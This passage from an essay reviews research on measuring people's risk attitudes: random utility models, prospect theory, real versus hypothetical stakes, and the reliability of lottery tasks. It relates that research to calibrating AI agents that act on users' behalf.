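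Apesteguia and Ballester estimated the practical effect of this flaw by re-analysing 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults, who had answered price lists like Holt and Laury's. The standard model gave an r of 0.66 for the whole group, compared with 0.75 for a model without the flaw. For the lottery above, those figures imply certainty equivalents of about $39 and $37, a difference too small to matter much. The gap was larger among the most cautious fifth, whose estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, or about $24 and $19.

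Those figures come from fitting the noise separately to each group. When Apesteguia and Ballester kept the noise at the level for the whole sample, the estimates for the most cautious fifth were 0.71 and 1.92, or about $38 and $19. A developer might well make this mistake by assuming one noise level for all users. An agent uses the formula only to estimate r and then picks the option with the highest expected utility, so the odd predictions do no direct harm. But a bad estimate of r would make the agent take too many risks for the users who most dislike them.

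### Repairs, and whether the criticism went too far

Apesteguia and Ballester solve this by putting the noise in r. In a *random-parameter model*, a user's r varies a little from one choice to the next, and each time she takes the option that is better given her r at that moment. The sure $40 is better whenever r is above about 0.635, so someone whose r averages 2 will nearly always take it. The last column of the table shows this model's predictions, with roughly the amount of noise Apesteguia and Ballester estimated for the Danish sample.

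On its own, this model implies that nobody ever picks a plainly worse option, such as a sure $2.00 over a sure $3.85 in the last row of Holt and Laury's list, but a few people do. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore add a *tremble*, a small chance of picking the wrong option by accident, which they put at about 5% for the Danish data.

Another repair compares certainty equivalents instead of utilities, so that the difference between two options is always in dollars. This works well when one option is a sure amount, but Keffert and Schweizer (2024) show in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* that it often fails when both are lotteries. They found the same kind of reversal in 36 of the 40 pairs from the Danish experiment. The other four were choices between two sure amounts. In one pair, the riskier lottery paid 4,500 or 50 crowns with equal chances and the safer one paid 2,500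 or 1,000. The gap between their certainty equivalents grows to about 1,340 crowns at r = 1.67, then shrinks towards 950, the gap between the two worst outcomes, because an extremely cautious person cares only about those outcomes.

Keffert and Schweizer nonetheless think that the criticism of the standard approach, while "extremely valid", may have gone too far. If two lotteries have the same worst outcome and differ only in that one has a little extra risk among its best outcomes, a risk-neutral person is indifferent between them. An extremely cautious person is nearly indifferent too, because the worst outcomes are the same. Somebody in between has the strongest preference for the safer lottery, so it seems wrong to reject a model because it does not predict ever safer choices as r increases. Keffert and Schweizer would attribute the problem to the pair of lotteries instead.

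Their alternative measures a preference by the amount of money that, if added to every outcome of the worse option, would make it as good as the better one. For the lottery in the table, this amount is about $5 at r = 1, $14 at r = 2 and $19 at r = 3. They prove that it rises with r for the most common designs, including Holt and Laury's. They also estimated r for each person in the Danish data. With a single noise level for everyone, the standard model compressed the estimates into a narrow range, but when the noise could differ between people, the estimates mostly agreed with those from better models.

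*Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows why fitting each user's noise separately does not completely fix the standard model. In its example, Anne has r = 0.8, Bob has r = 0.3, and Bob's choices are noisier. When they choose between a sure $8 and an even chance of $4 or $12, the model predicts that Anne takes the sure amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When all the amounts are tripled, it predicts 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob, so Anne is now less likely than Bob to play safe, even though she is more cautious.

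The formula for utility explains the reversal. Tripling the stakes multiplies every difference in utility by 3^(1−r), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, while the noise stays the same. For anyone with r above 1, the differences shrink, so the model predicts that very cautious people will choose more randomly as the stakes rise. This is a problem for a developer who asks users about small bets and then lets the agent manage their savings.

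Sung and Wincelberg prove that some such reversal will always occur with this utility function, even if the noise differs between people and (within mild limits) between pairs of lotteries. Using certainty equivalents does not rule it out. They recommend other families of utility functions, such as mixtures of two fixed curves in varying proportions. Their result is compatible with Keffert and Schweizer's because it shows only that some pair of lotteries will produce a reversal, and the usual pairs may not. For a set-up screen, it is probably enough to offer choices between sure amounts and lotteries, compare them in dollars and keep the stakes close to those the agent will handle.

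### What a fixed theory leaves out

All these repairs still assume that the user maximises expected utility, apart from some noise, so the choices that Allais described remain a problem. Most people take a certain $1 million over a lottery that will almost certainly pay at least as much but might pay nothing, yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The difference in expected utility between the safer and riskier options is the same in both pairs, so the logistic formula must predict the same chance of choosing the safer option each time. If a user always takes the certain million and always chooses the 10% chance of $5 million, the best fit gives every option a 50% chance, as if she chose at random, even though her answers are consistent.

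Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which adjusts the probability p of doing better than the worst outcome, can accommodate her. For a bet with two outcomes, the formula is:

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

This r(p) is a weighting function and has nothing to do with the coefficient r. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of an even bet that wins 200 or loses 100, in units of utility. Its expected utility is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50. With r(p) = p², it is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the user should refuse it. A power above 1 shrinks the weight on the better outcome and makes a person risk averse. A power below 1 does the opposite: with the square root of p, the same bet is worth 112. (Clatterbuck and colleagues state this rule the wrong way round in their appendix, although their worked example is correct.)

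With r(p) = p², a user prefers the certain million as long as $5 million is worth less than 2.99 times as much to her as $1 million. She prefers the 10% chance of $5 million as long as that ratio is above 1.21. Any ratio between 1.21 and 2.99 therefore fits both choices, including the 2.24 that comes from taking the square root of money.

*Weighted-linear utility*, a rival theory that Bottomley and Williamson defend, adjusts the weight on an outcome according to how good it is instead of how probable it is. With the weights that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, and with money treated as utility, the toss between $100 and $10 would be worth about $46, less than its average of $55.

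*Prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, differs more radically. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and losses count for more than equal gains. They also give too much weight to small probabilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two programmes for an epidemic that threatens 600 people. One saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the certain option, but 78% preferred the gamble when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths. A model based only on final outcomes cannot explain this, and it suggests that the wording of a set-up question could change the risk attitude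 that an agent learns.

These theories can agree on one question and disagree on another. In prospect theory, a common estimate is that a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. Without probability weighting, the bet on +200 or −100 is worth about 53 − 65 = −12, so the user refuses it under prospect theory too. Suppose the same user can then choose between a sure 1,000 and an even chance of 1,200 or 900, which is the same bet with 1,000 added to both outcomes. Under risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 975, so the user still refuses. Under prospect theory, neither outcome is now a loss and the gamble is worth about as much as a sure 1,049, so the user accepts. A developer who asked only the first question could not tell which theory to use for the second.

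If the developer picks the wrong model, the agent can misjudge what the user likes. The expected-utility model above estimated that B was worth 6.3 to Kate, because she switched to A at a 63% chance. But she would switch at the same point if she valued B at 4 and squared the probabilities, as in the earlier account of her booking, because 0.63² × 10 is about 4. Suppose that account is correct, and she can have either a guaranteed table at A or B, decided by a coin toss, or an 80% chance of a table at A and otherwise no dinner. To her, the coin toss is worth 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5 and the chance of A is worth 0.64 × 10 = 6.4. The expected-utility model values them at 8.2 and 8.0, so it wrongly ranks the coin toss higher.

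Tung and colleagues looked for this effect in simulations of a robot moving among pedestrians. They generated comparisons from artificial users, some of whom maximised expected utility while others followed prospect theory. They then fitted two Bradley–Terry models to the answers, one based on expected utility and the other on prospect theory. When the users followed prospect theory, the expected-utility model made noticeably worse choices, and more data did not eliminate the difference. When the users maximised expected utility, the expected-utility model did better, because the prospect-theory model had more parameters to estimate and used its data less efficiently. These results are preliminary and involved no human participants.

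### Learning without a theory

Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that any existing theory is good enough to build into an agent. They argue that behavioural economists have rejected expected utility as a description of behaviour without agreeing on a replacement. Different people seem to follow different theories, even in the same experiment. One person may not follow any single theory either. Many people buy both insurance, which takes an aversion to risk, and lottery tickets, which take a taste for it. Clatterbuck and colleagues think a system that learns the reward function directly from a user's behaviour and feedback is likely to do better.

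In its purest form, such a system would take in all of a lottery's payoffs and probabilities and produce a score, with no built-in rule for combining them. The developer could fit it with the same Bradley–Terry loss. With enough answers to learn from, it could represent Allais's choices, or a user who is cautious about flights and reckless about restaurants.

With only five possible payoffs, and probabilities that are multiples of 10%, there are 1,001 different lotteries and about half a million pairs. A theory such as expected utility lets the system use a handful of answers to predict choices between all the other pairs. Without one, the system has little basis for going beyond the pairs it has seen, and in Ellis and Huang's experiment each AI agent had just 13 choices to work with. Tung and colleagues' simulations suggest that even a few extra parameters can hurt performance when data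 are limited.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite the economists Harrison and Rutström, who recommend estimating "a latent structural model of choice", and they present this as an alternative to fitting theories of risk. This seems to be weak support, because structural estimation in economics usually means fitting models of just this kind, with a utility function and some noise. Keffert and Schweizer use the term in that sense.

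This optimism about machine learning is also in some tension with their worry about fitting the noise in lottery choices, since flexible models are the most likely to fit noise. A developer could reconcile the two by learning the general pattern from many people and using each user's answers only to adjust it. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention pretraining on population-level data as a possible aid, and Bose and colleagues' chatbot got most of its benefit from other users' data. With this approach, the developer would need far fewer answers from each user, but the agent would start from the assumption that she resembles the people in the training data.

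## Do hypothetical choices match choices with real money?

Even a well-fitted model can only reproduce the attitude in the user's answers, and a user choosing between imaginary sums may not answer as she would with real money. Kahneman and Tversky discussed this problem in their 1979 paper introducing prospect theory. They pointed out that laboratory experiments typically use small bets, repeated many times, which makes the results hard to apply elsewhere. Hypothetical questions can involve any sum. But in a passage that Holt and Laury quote, Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that hypothetical answers are useful only if people can usually predict what they would really do and have no special reason to hide their preferences.

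Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that people do know this. Their main example is Holt and Laury's experiment, which tested the assumption directly.

### Raising the stakes

The price list with prizes between $0.10 and $3.85 was the first of four tasks in the experiment. Participants then saw the same list with every payoff multiplied by 20, 50 or 90, first hypothetically and then for real money. Finally, they repeated the original list. At 20 times the original payoffs, the safer option paid $40 or $32 and the riskier one $77 or $2. At 90 times, the safer option paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one $346.50 or $9. To play for the high real payoffs, participants had to give up their winnings from the first task, and all of them agreed.

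Of the 212 participants, 130 did all four tasks. Another 57 skipped the hypothetical list and 25 skipped the high real one. These are the average numbers of safe choices:

| High payoffs | People | Low real, first | High hypothetical | High real | Low real, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 175 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

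Raising the hypothetical payoffs hardly changed the answers, but raising the real ones made people much more cautious. Of the 150 people who played for 20 times the original payoffs, 84 became more risk averse than they had been with low payoffs, 20 became less so and 46 did not change. At 90 times the original payoffs, 6 of the 18 participants refused any chance of ending up with $9, taking the riskier option only in the last row, where it paid $346.50 for certain.

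Holt and Laury concluded that people cannot imagine how they would behave with a lot at stake and typically underestimate how much they will avoid risk. If so, an agent that learned from hypothetical choices would take too much risk with large sums. Paying users a few dollars for their answers would not solve this, because low real payoffs and high hypothetical payoffs produced nearly the same answers.

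### Did the order of the tasks matter?

The high real payoffs always came after the low ones, so practice might have made people more cautious. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) raised this objection in a published comment and tested it in an experiment with real money. They gave 123 people at the University of South Carolina the low-payoff list followed by a list with payoffs ten times higher. Another 55 people saw only the higher payoffs.

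The average coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, was 0.37 with the low payoffs. With the higher payoffs, it was 0.57 when people had not already done the low-payoff list and 0.74 when they had. For a coin toss between $100 and $10, these figures imply certainty equivalents of about $46, $42 and $37, respectively. Higher stakes therefore raised r by 0.20, and having done the task before added another 0.17.

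Holt and Laury's participants gave roughly their original answers again in the last task, which seems to show that practice made little difference. But Harrison and colleagues note that people may simply have wanted to be consistent. Harrison's team still agreed that higher real payoffs make people more cautious. In Holt and Laury's experiment, the high hypothetical list always came before the high real one, so order may also explain some of the gap between hypothetical and real choices. Harrison's experiment had no hypothetical condition, so it could not show how much.

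In their reply, Holt and Laury reported a new experiment with 216 economics undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Most of them, 168 people, completed only one list each, so there was no order to worry about:

| | Safe choices, original payoffs | Safe choices, 20 times the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 5.7 (48 people) | 6.7 (48 people) |
| Hypothetical | 5.6 (36 people) | 5.7 (36 people) |

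The gap between real and hypothetical choices was 0.1 of a safe choice with the original payoffs and one full safe choice with the higher payoffs. Order effects do not explain away the high-payoff gap, but its size is quite uncertain because the groups were fairly small. If the answers were as spread out as in the 2002 experiment, a 95% confidence interval for that gap would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 choices.

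### Experiments that found little difference

Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues (2021), in *To pay or not to pay*, asked whether surveys in poor areas could do without payments. Carrying cash can put interviewers in danger, and paying some people more than others because of luck can cause resentment. They shortened the price list to five rows, in which the chance of the higher payoff was 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%. They then randomly assigned people to one of three groups, in which they paid everybody, one person in ten, or nobody. These are the average numbers of safe choices out of five:

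| Place | Participants | Everybody paid | One in ten paid | Nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seville, Spain | 179 students | 2.85 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| Kano, Nigeria | 360 parents | 3.08 | 2.86 | 3.09 |
| Santa Rosa de Copán, Honduras | 360 parents | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.14 |

Paying everybody made no significant difference in any of the three countries. Because a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect, Brañas-Garza and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than some limit. They set the limit at one safe choice, the difference in Holt and Laury's reply, and ruled out a difference that large in all three countries.

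This limit is too generous for a list with half as many rows. Someone who would make six safe choices on the full list gives the same answers on the short one as someone who would make eight, because both pick the safer option at 60% and the riskier one at 90%. In Holt and Laury's 2002 data at 20 times the payoffs, the gap between real and hypothetical choices shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.6 if we convert the answers to the five rows. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.5. The results from Spain and Nigeria passed that test, while those from Honduras were inconclusive.

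Paying only a few users would save a developer money, but it may change how much risk users take. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that students in Spain with a one-in-ten chance of payment took more risks than those who were sure to be paid and those who knew they would get nothing. They found no such effect in Nigeria or Honduras. They suggest that the students in Spain may have linked the chance of payment to the lottery itself.

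Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, ran a larger study with 821 private investors at a German bank, 244 professional investors and 415 students at the University of Innsbruck. Everyone did four tasks:

- Holt and Laury's price list.
- A series of choices between a sure amount and an even chance of €45 or nothing.
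- A menu of six coin tosses.
- A decision about how much of €24 to put into a project that would return either 2.5 times the investment or nothing, with equal chances.

Students saw a quarter of these amounts. About half the participants received only a fixed fee, and the others also received their winnings from one randomly chosen task.

Payment made no significant difference in 10 of the 12 comparisons (four tasks for each of three groups). The exceptions were on Holt and Laury's list, where the students and the professional investors were slightly more cautious when they could win money, by 0.27 of a standard deviation, or less than half a safe choice. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for twelve comparisons, though both are in the direction that Holt and Laury would expect. Samples of this size would very probably have revealed a difference of one whole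 safe choice, which is about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Hackethal and colleagues also found no sign that people took more care when they were paid. Unpaid participants generally spent about as long on the tasks as paid ones, and they were no more likely to drop out or to switch back on the price list.

A 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth seems less favourable to hypothetical questions. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites its finding that hypothetical stakes changed the typical result on at least one measure in 26 of 36 studies. But the review covered many kinds of task, including tests of memory and judgement, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues point out that in it, payment did not seem to matter for choices between risky gambles.

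### Do the stakes explain the disagreement?

The studies that disagree mostly tested different amounts of money. Holt and Laury found almost no gap when the largest prize was $3.85, and a clear gap only when it was $77 or more. The largest prize in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' experiments was €10 in Spain and 200 naira (about 50 US cents) in Nigeria, so even going by Holt and Laury's results, we would expect little gap there.

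Hackethal and colleagues' investors could win up to €46 on the price list, about 12 times the original payoff. But the list had only a one-in-four chance of being the task that counted, and each row then had a one-in-ten chance of being picked. Each answer therefore had a 1 in 40 chance of affecting a participant's pay, compared with 1 in 10 in Holt and Laury's experiments. Allowing for this, the investors were playing for only about three times the original payoffs. Hackethal and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for high stakes.

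Stake size does not fully explain the differences between hypothetical and real choices, though. The private investors' stakes were four times as large as the students', yet only the students showed a significant gap between hypothetical and real choices on the price list. The investors may have cared less about €46 because they were older and richer, but that is a guess. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also mention a 2002 study by Kühberger and others in which hypothetical choices matched real ones for both small and large payoffs.

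Hypothetical answers probably measure average caution well enough for an agent that books restaurants. They are more likely to mislead an agent that manages savings, and the error would lead it to take too much risk. But the evidence for a gap between hypothetical and real choices at high stakes comes mainly from a few hundred people at American universities, and even their largest prize was small compared with most people's savings.

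### Can a developer correct for the gap?

If real money made everyone more cautious by the same amount, a developer could ask hypothetical questions and adjust the answers. Holt and Laury fitted a utility function that describes how caution grew with the size of the real payoffs:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−a·x^(1−r))) / a, with r = 0.269 and a = 0.029

Here relative risk aversion rises with the payoff. At a payoff of x it equals r + a(1−r)x^(1−r), which is about 0.30 at $2, 0.78 at $77 and 1.79 at $346.50. The function fits most of their data closely, but its results soon become strange as the sums grow, so a developer could not safely use it for someone's savings. For example, it implies that a typical participant would value a coin toss between $10,000 and $20,000 at only about $10,400.

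The size of the change also varied from person to person. Of the 93 people who answered both the real and the hypothetical list at 20 times the original payoffs, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 were equally cautious and 7 were less cautious. The average rose by about one safe choice, so those 44 must have made, on average, over two more safe choices each. Ordinary inconsistency probably doesn't explain this, since very few people changed by more than one choice between the first and last low-payoff tasks. Two users with identical hypothetical answers could therefore differ by two or more safe choices with real money, and adding the same correction to both would not capture that difference.

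Comparing averages cannot show whether individuals would choose differently for real money. Suppose Kate makes seven safe choices on a hypothetical list and Nate makes three, but with real money Kate would make three and Nate seven. The average and spread would be the same, but a developer who trusted the hypothetical answers would give each of them an agent that suited the other.

Fitzgerald makes a more general version of this point with a simple model of an experiment:

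Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + error

Y is the outcome, such as the number of safe choices. D is 1 for people who receive some treatment and 0 for everyone else, and S is 1 when the stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. The usual comparison between hypothetical and real stakes estimates β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who receive the treatment, and this sum can be zero even when β₃ is large. The treatment's effect is β₁ with real stakes and β₁ + β₃ with hypothetical ones, so a researcher who wants to know whether hypothetical stakes distort this effect needs β₃ by itself.

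Holt and Laury's reply shows how this can matter. If the treatment is multiplying the payoffs by 20, their averages give β₁ = 1.0, β₂ = −0.1 and β₃ = −0.9. The effect of raising the stakes is therefore only a tenth as large when measured with hypothetical questions. Someone who compared real and hypothetical choices only at the original payoffs would see a difference of 0.1 and might conclude that payment was unnecessary.

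Fitzgerald adds that the same caution applies to differences between groups and to correlations. One recent study partly justified its use of hypothetical questions by citing Brañas-Garza and colleagues' results, and then found that doctors were less risk averse about money than students. Hypothetical stakes might affect doctors and students differently, so the true difference could be larger, smaller or reversed. An agent's developer faces a similar problem, because the purpose of calibration is to find differences between users.

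Asking the same people both ways gives better evidence. Hackethal and colleagues invited their students back six months later to do the tasks under the other payment condition, and 213 did. The averages again showed no significant difference, and individuals tended to make the same or similar choices with and without payment. This is reassuring about small stakes, but the same comparison would be useful for sums that people would really mind losing.

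### Are an agent's questions hypothetical at all?

Clatterbuck and colleagues expect set-up questions to be even less valid than laboratory ones, because experimenters usually carry out one of a participant's choices and an agent presumably won't. But the agent will act on a user's answers, so they can have much larger consequences than a laboratory bet, even though nobody will pay her $3.85 for her answer to row 5. According to the Charles Schwab table that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to $389,519 by 2014 in the conservative portfolio and to $892,028 in the aggressive one. A saver who picks a portfolio during set-up and lets the agent invest in it has more at stake than anyone in Holt and Laury's experiments.

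This gives users a good reason to be honest. Someone who pretends to be bold will get an agent that takes more risk than she wants. But honesty meets only one of Kahneman and Tversky's two conditions, because an honest user can still be wrong about how she would behave.

She may also feel that little depends on her answers. In Holt and Laury's experiments, each row had a one-in-ten chance of deciding how much the participant took home that day. During set-up, an answer slightly changes an estimate of r, which may change some bookings months later. The user sees none of this, so she could easily treat the questions as a quiz.

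Developers could make it more obvious that a user's answers affect what the agent does. A travel agent could offer two available itineraries for the user's next trip and book the one she picks, so the choice would be real. Clatterbuck and colleagues also recommend that questions resemble actual decisions as closely as possible. This is harder for retirement savings, where results take decades. But the developer could at least tell a random half of new users what the agent would do with each answer, and check whether they choose more cautiously than the other half.

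### Which preferences should the agent follow?

All these comparisons treat the choice with real money as correct and the hypothetical choice as a prediction of it. This makes sense if the agent should do what the user would do, but perhaps it should instead do what she thinks is right. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave this question open and suggest that the answer may depend on the context and the agent's role.

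A saver might choose the aggressive portfolio in a questionnaire, then get nervous when she has to move the money and pick the conservative one. If the agent should copy her behaviour, the questionnaire overstates her tolerance for risk. But she may want an agent because she thinks her nerves make her a bad investor. In that case she would want it to follow the questionnaire, and her conservative choice would not be evidence that her questionnaire answer was wrong.

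Both views have some merit. People do not always want an agent to repeat their own behaviour, especially if they think it could do better. But they can be mistaken about their own preferences, and being nervous may make the saver notice something she overlooked when the loss was imaginary. She is also the one who will have to live with the loss. Holt and Laury's participants were not obviously making a mistake when they turned down a chance of winning $346.50 to guarantee at least $144.

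Even if stated preferences should take priority over paid choices, a hypothetical lottery choice is a strange way to state them. The user says which lottery she would take, but the developer wants to know how much risk the agent should take for her. Someone who enjoys a gamble might truthfully pick the riskier lottery and still want an agent to be careful with her pension. It would be better to ask her directly, "Which of these should I choose for you?" A paid choice could not show that her answer was wrong, although it might give her a reason to reconsider.

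The saver's deep preferences may differ from both what she says and what she does. If she cares most about a secure retirement, she might be too bold in the questionnaire and too timid when she moves the money. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that in such cases developers would have to impose limits they did not learn from the user. Developers would then need to judge users' real values, which many users might resent.

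A less intrusive option is for the agent to tell the saver that she chose the aggressive portfolio in the questionnaire but has picked the safer investment every time since, and ask which choice she would like it to follow. Her reply would still be a stated preference, but she would give it knowing how she behaves with real money.

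## Do lottery measures agree with each other and with themselves over time?

Whatever the stakes, an agent can rely on a user's answers only if she would answer much the same way next month and on a different set of questions about the same thing. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that lottery choices meet either condition, so they trust self-reports more. A much larger body of evidence has appeared since their September 2024 paper.

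### Asking the same people again

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, gathered long-running surveys that had measured the same people's attitude to risk at least twice. They found 33 with public data, covering 579,114 respondents and 358 different measures, which they sorted into three categories:

- *Propensity measures* ask how willing people are to take risks, either in general or in one area of life. Most consist of a single question.
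- *Frequency measures* ask how often people do something risky, such as how many times they drank alcohol in the last seven days.
- *Behavioural measures* set a task, with real or hypothetical money, and infer the attitude from what people do. Lotteries belong here, along with games such as pumping up a simulated balloon.

They also labelled each measure with one of 14 domains, such as smoking, driving or investment. The behavioural measures covered only four of these, mostly financial ones.

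When people's scores differ between two surveys, some of the difference is random error and some may be real change. To separate the two, Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a curve to the correlation between scores taken t years apart:

correlation = rel × (change × (s^t − 1) + 1)

Here rel is the reliability, "change" is the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and s is the fraction of that changeable part that lasts from one year to the next. At t = 0 the correlation equals rel, so the estimated reliability is the correlation expected between a test and a repeat taken before anyone's attitude had time to change.

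| Category | Reliability | 95% interval | Average correlation between two measures in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52–0.70 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.20 |

On these figures, about three quarters of the differences between people's scores on a typical behavioural task are random error. Investment tasks were a little more reliable (0.33) and insurance tasks a little less (0.21). Adding items generally made a measure more reliable, but a single question about willingness to take risks was usually more reliable than the behavioural tasks, even though most of them already had many items.

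Measures from different categories correlated even more weakly, at around 0.1 or lower on average, so knowing that Kate makes cautious lottery choices barely helps predict whether she will call herself cautious.

The estimate for behavioural tasks rests on only 1,674 of the 74,264 retest correlations, usually over shorter intervals, because few surveys have room for long instructions and payments. Differences between surveys explained 18.8% of the variation in retest correlations, while the category of measure explained 4.2%. How a survey collects its data may therefore matter a great deal, and the retest correlation for a developer's own set-up screen could be higher or lower than 0.25.

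### What a reliability of 0.25 means for one user

Suppose that true attitudes have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that each user's score is her true attitude plus random error:

x = θ + e

Reliability is the share of the variance in x that comes from θ. If the error has variance σ², the reliability is ρ = 1/(1 + σ²), so σ² = (1 − ρ)/ρ. At a reliability of 0.25, the error variance is 3.

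If a developer calibrates the agent to each user by taking every score at face value, the estimate of the user's attitude is off by e, and the mean squared error is 3. If the developer instead gives everybody the population average, the estimate is off by θ, and the mean squared error is only 1.

The developer can do better than either by moving each score part of the way towards the average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. If she multiplies the score by b, the mean squared error is (1 − b)² + b²σ². This is smallest when b equals the reliability ρ, which gives an error of 1 − ρ.

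| What the agent uses | Mean squared error, reliability 0.25 | Mean squared error, reliability 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's raw score | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| The population average | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The shrunken score | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Raw scores beat the average only when reliability is above 0.5.

Suppose that users' coefficients of relative risk aversion, r, average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that Kate's lottery choices give an r of 1.1. Taken at face value, her r makes a coin toss between $100 and $10 worth about $30 to her. The shrunken estimate is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65, which makes the toss worth about $40, compared with $43 for the average user. Kate's agent should therefore treat her as only slightly more cautious than the average user.

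The calculation assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the user's attitude. It also assumes that the developer knows the average and spread of attitudes among her users, that the published reliabilities apply to those users, and that squared error is a fair measure of the harm the errors cause.

The most important assumption is that the score measures the attitude the agent needs. Suppose the agent needs the attitude behind people's lottery choices, but the developer asks for a self-rating. If self-ratings correlate at 0.1 with noisy lottery scores, they correlate at about 0.1/√0.25 = 0.2 with the attitude behind those scores. The best possible use of the self-rating then leaves an error of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, worse than the 0.75 from the unreliable lotteries. If the agent instead needs whatever self-ratings measure, the same reasoning gives lottery choices an error of about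 0.98. So self-ratings give the 0.39 error in the table only if they measure the attitude the agent needs.

### When the form of the question changes the answer

Some inconsistencies follow a pattern and so are not random error. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large one. A typical pair from this research looks like this:

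- A 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, worth $3.86 on average.
- An 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50, worth $3.85 on average.

When asked which of two bets they would rather play, many people picked the likely win. But when asked the least they would sell each bet for, they usually put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had picked the likely win. Psychologists call this pattern a *preference reversal*.

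In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments that they said they had designed to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They suspected, among other things, that people were careless because nothing was at stake. When participants played for real money, those who picked the likely win still put a higher price on the long shot about 70% of the time, compared with 56% when no money was involved. The opposite reversal was much rarer, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone. The usual explanation is that naming a price makes people think first of the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think more about the chance of winning.

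A developer can therefore get several incompatible risk attitudes from one user. Suppose Kate prefers a 90% chance of $10 to a 20% chance of $50, but her lowest selling price is $8 for the first and $12 for the second. If she maximises expected utility, her choice implies an r above about 0.07, her $8 price implies 0.53, and her $12 price implies −0.13, which is risk seeking. An agent that acted on all these answers could lose her money by trading in a circle. It would pay up to $4 to swap the $10 lottery for the $50 one, based on her prices, and then swap back for nothing, based on her choice.

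Buying and selling prices can also give different results, because people generally ask more to give up a lottery than they would pay to get it. Someone who would pay at most $40 for a coin toss between $100 and nothing, but would not sell it for less than $55, has an r of 0.24 as a buyer and −0.16 as a seller. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) cites a study by Berg and colleagues that compared a pricing task with two kinds of auction. The study found no significant correlation between participants' rankings in the three tasks, so people who looked relatively cautious in one did not reliably look cautious in another.

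### Many measures, the same people

Differences like these would matter less if they shifted everyone's results equally, because a developer could then correct for a method that makes people look bolder. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The risk elicitation puzzle* by giving 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 six tasks during a day-long session in Basel or Berlin. Each participant had a bonus that they could double or lose.

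| Task | What participants did | Share who were risk averse |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | Pumped up a balloon for more money, and stopped before it burst | 100% |
| Several price lists | Chose between a fixed lottery and 56 others, with gains and losses | 84% |
| Adaptive lotteries | Chose between pairs adjusted to their earlier answers | 77% |
| Holt and Laury's list | Made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery | 76% |
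| Marbles | Chose between an even bet and another bet shown as black and white dots | 68% |
| Cards | Turned over winning cards until they stopped or hit a losing card | 21% |

Pedroni and colleagues found that 88% of participants were risk averse in at least one task and risk seeking in another. Two tasks account for most of this, because everyone was risk averse with the balloon and 79% were risk seeking with the cards. Participants' rankings are better evidence of whether the tasks agree, since a person could be bolder with cards than with balloons and still be among the most cautious people in both. But these rankings were only weakly correlated between tasks, at 0.06 to 0.34. The three sets of lotteries agreed somewhat better than the rest, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.34.

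Pedroni and colleagues found little evidence that a simple count of risky choices misses a stable way of deciding. They fitted prospect theory, expected utility and a model of random choice to three of the tasks. Prospect theory was the best fit for 81% of participants on the price lists, but expected utility was the best fit for 51% on the adaptive lotteries. Only 17% of participants had the same best-fitting model in all three tasks, and the correlations between parameter estimates from different tasks were never much above 0.1. This supports Clatterbuck and colleagues' doubts about building one theory into an agent, but it also weakens their hope that a flexible model of lottery choices would find a more consistent pattern.

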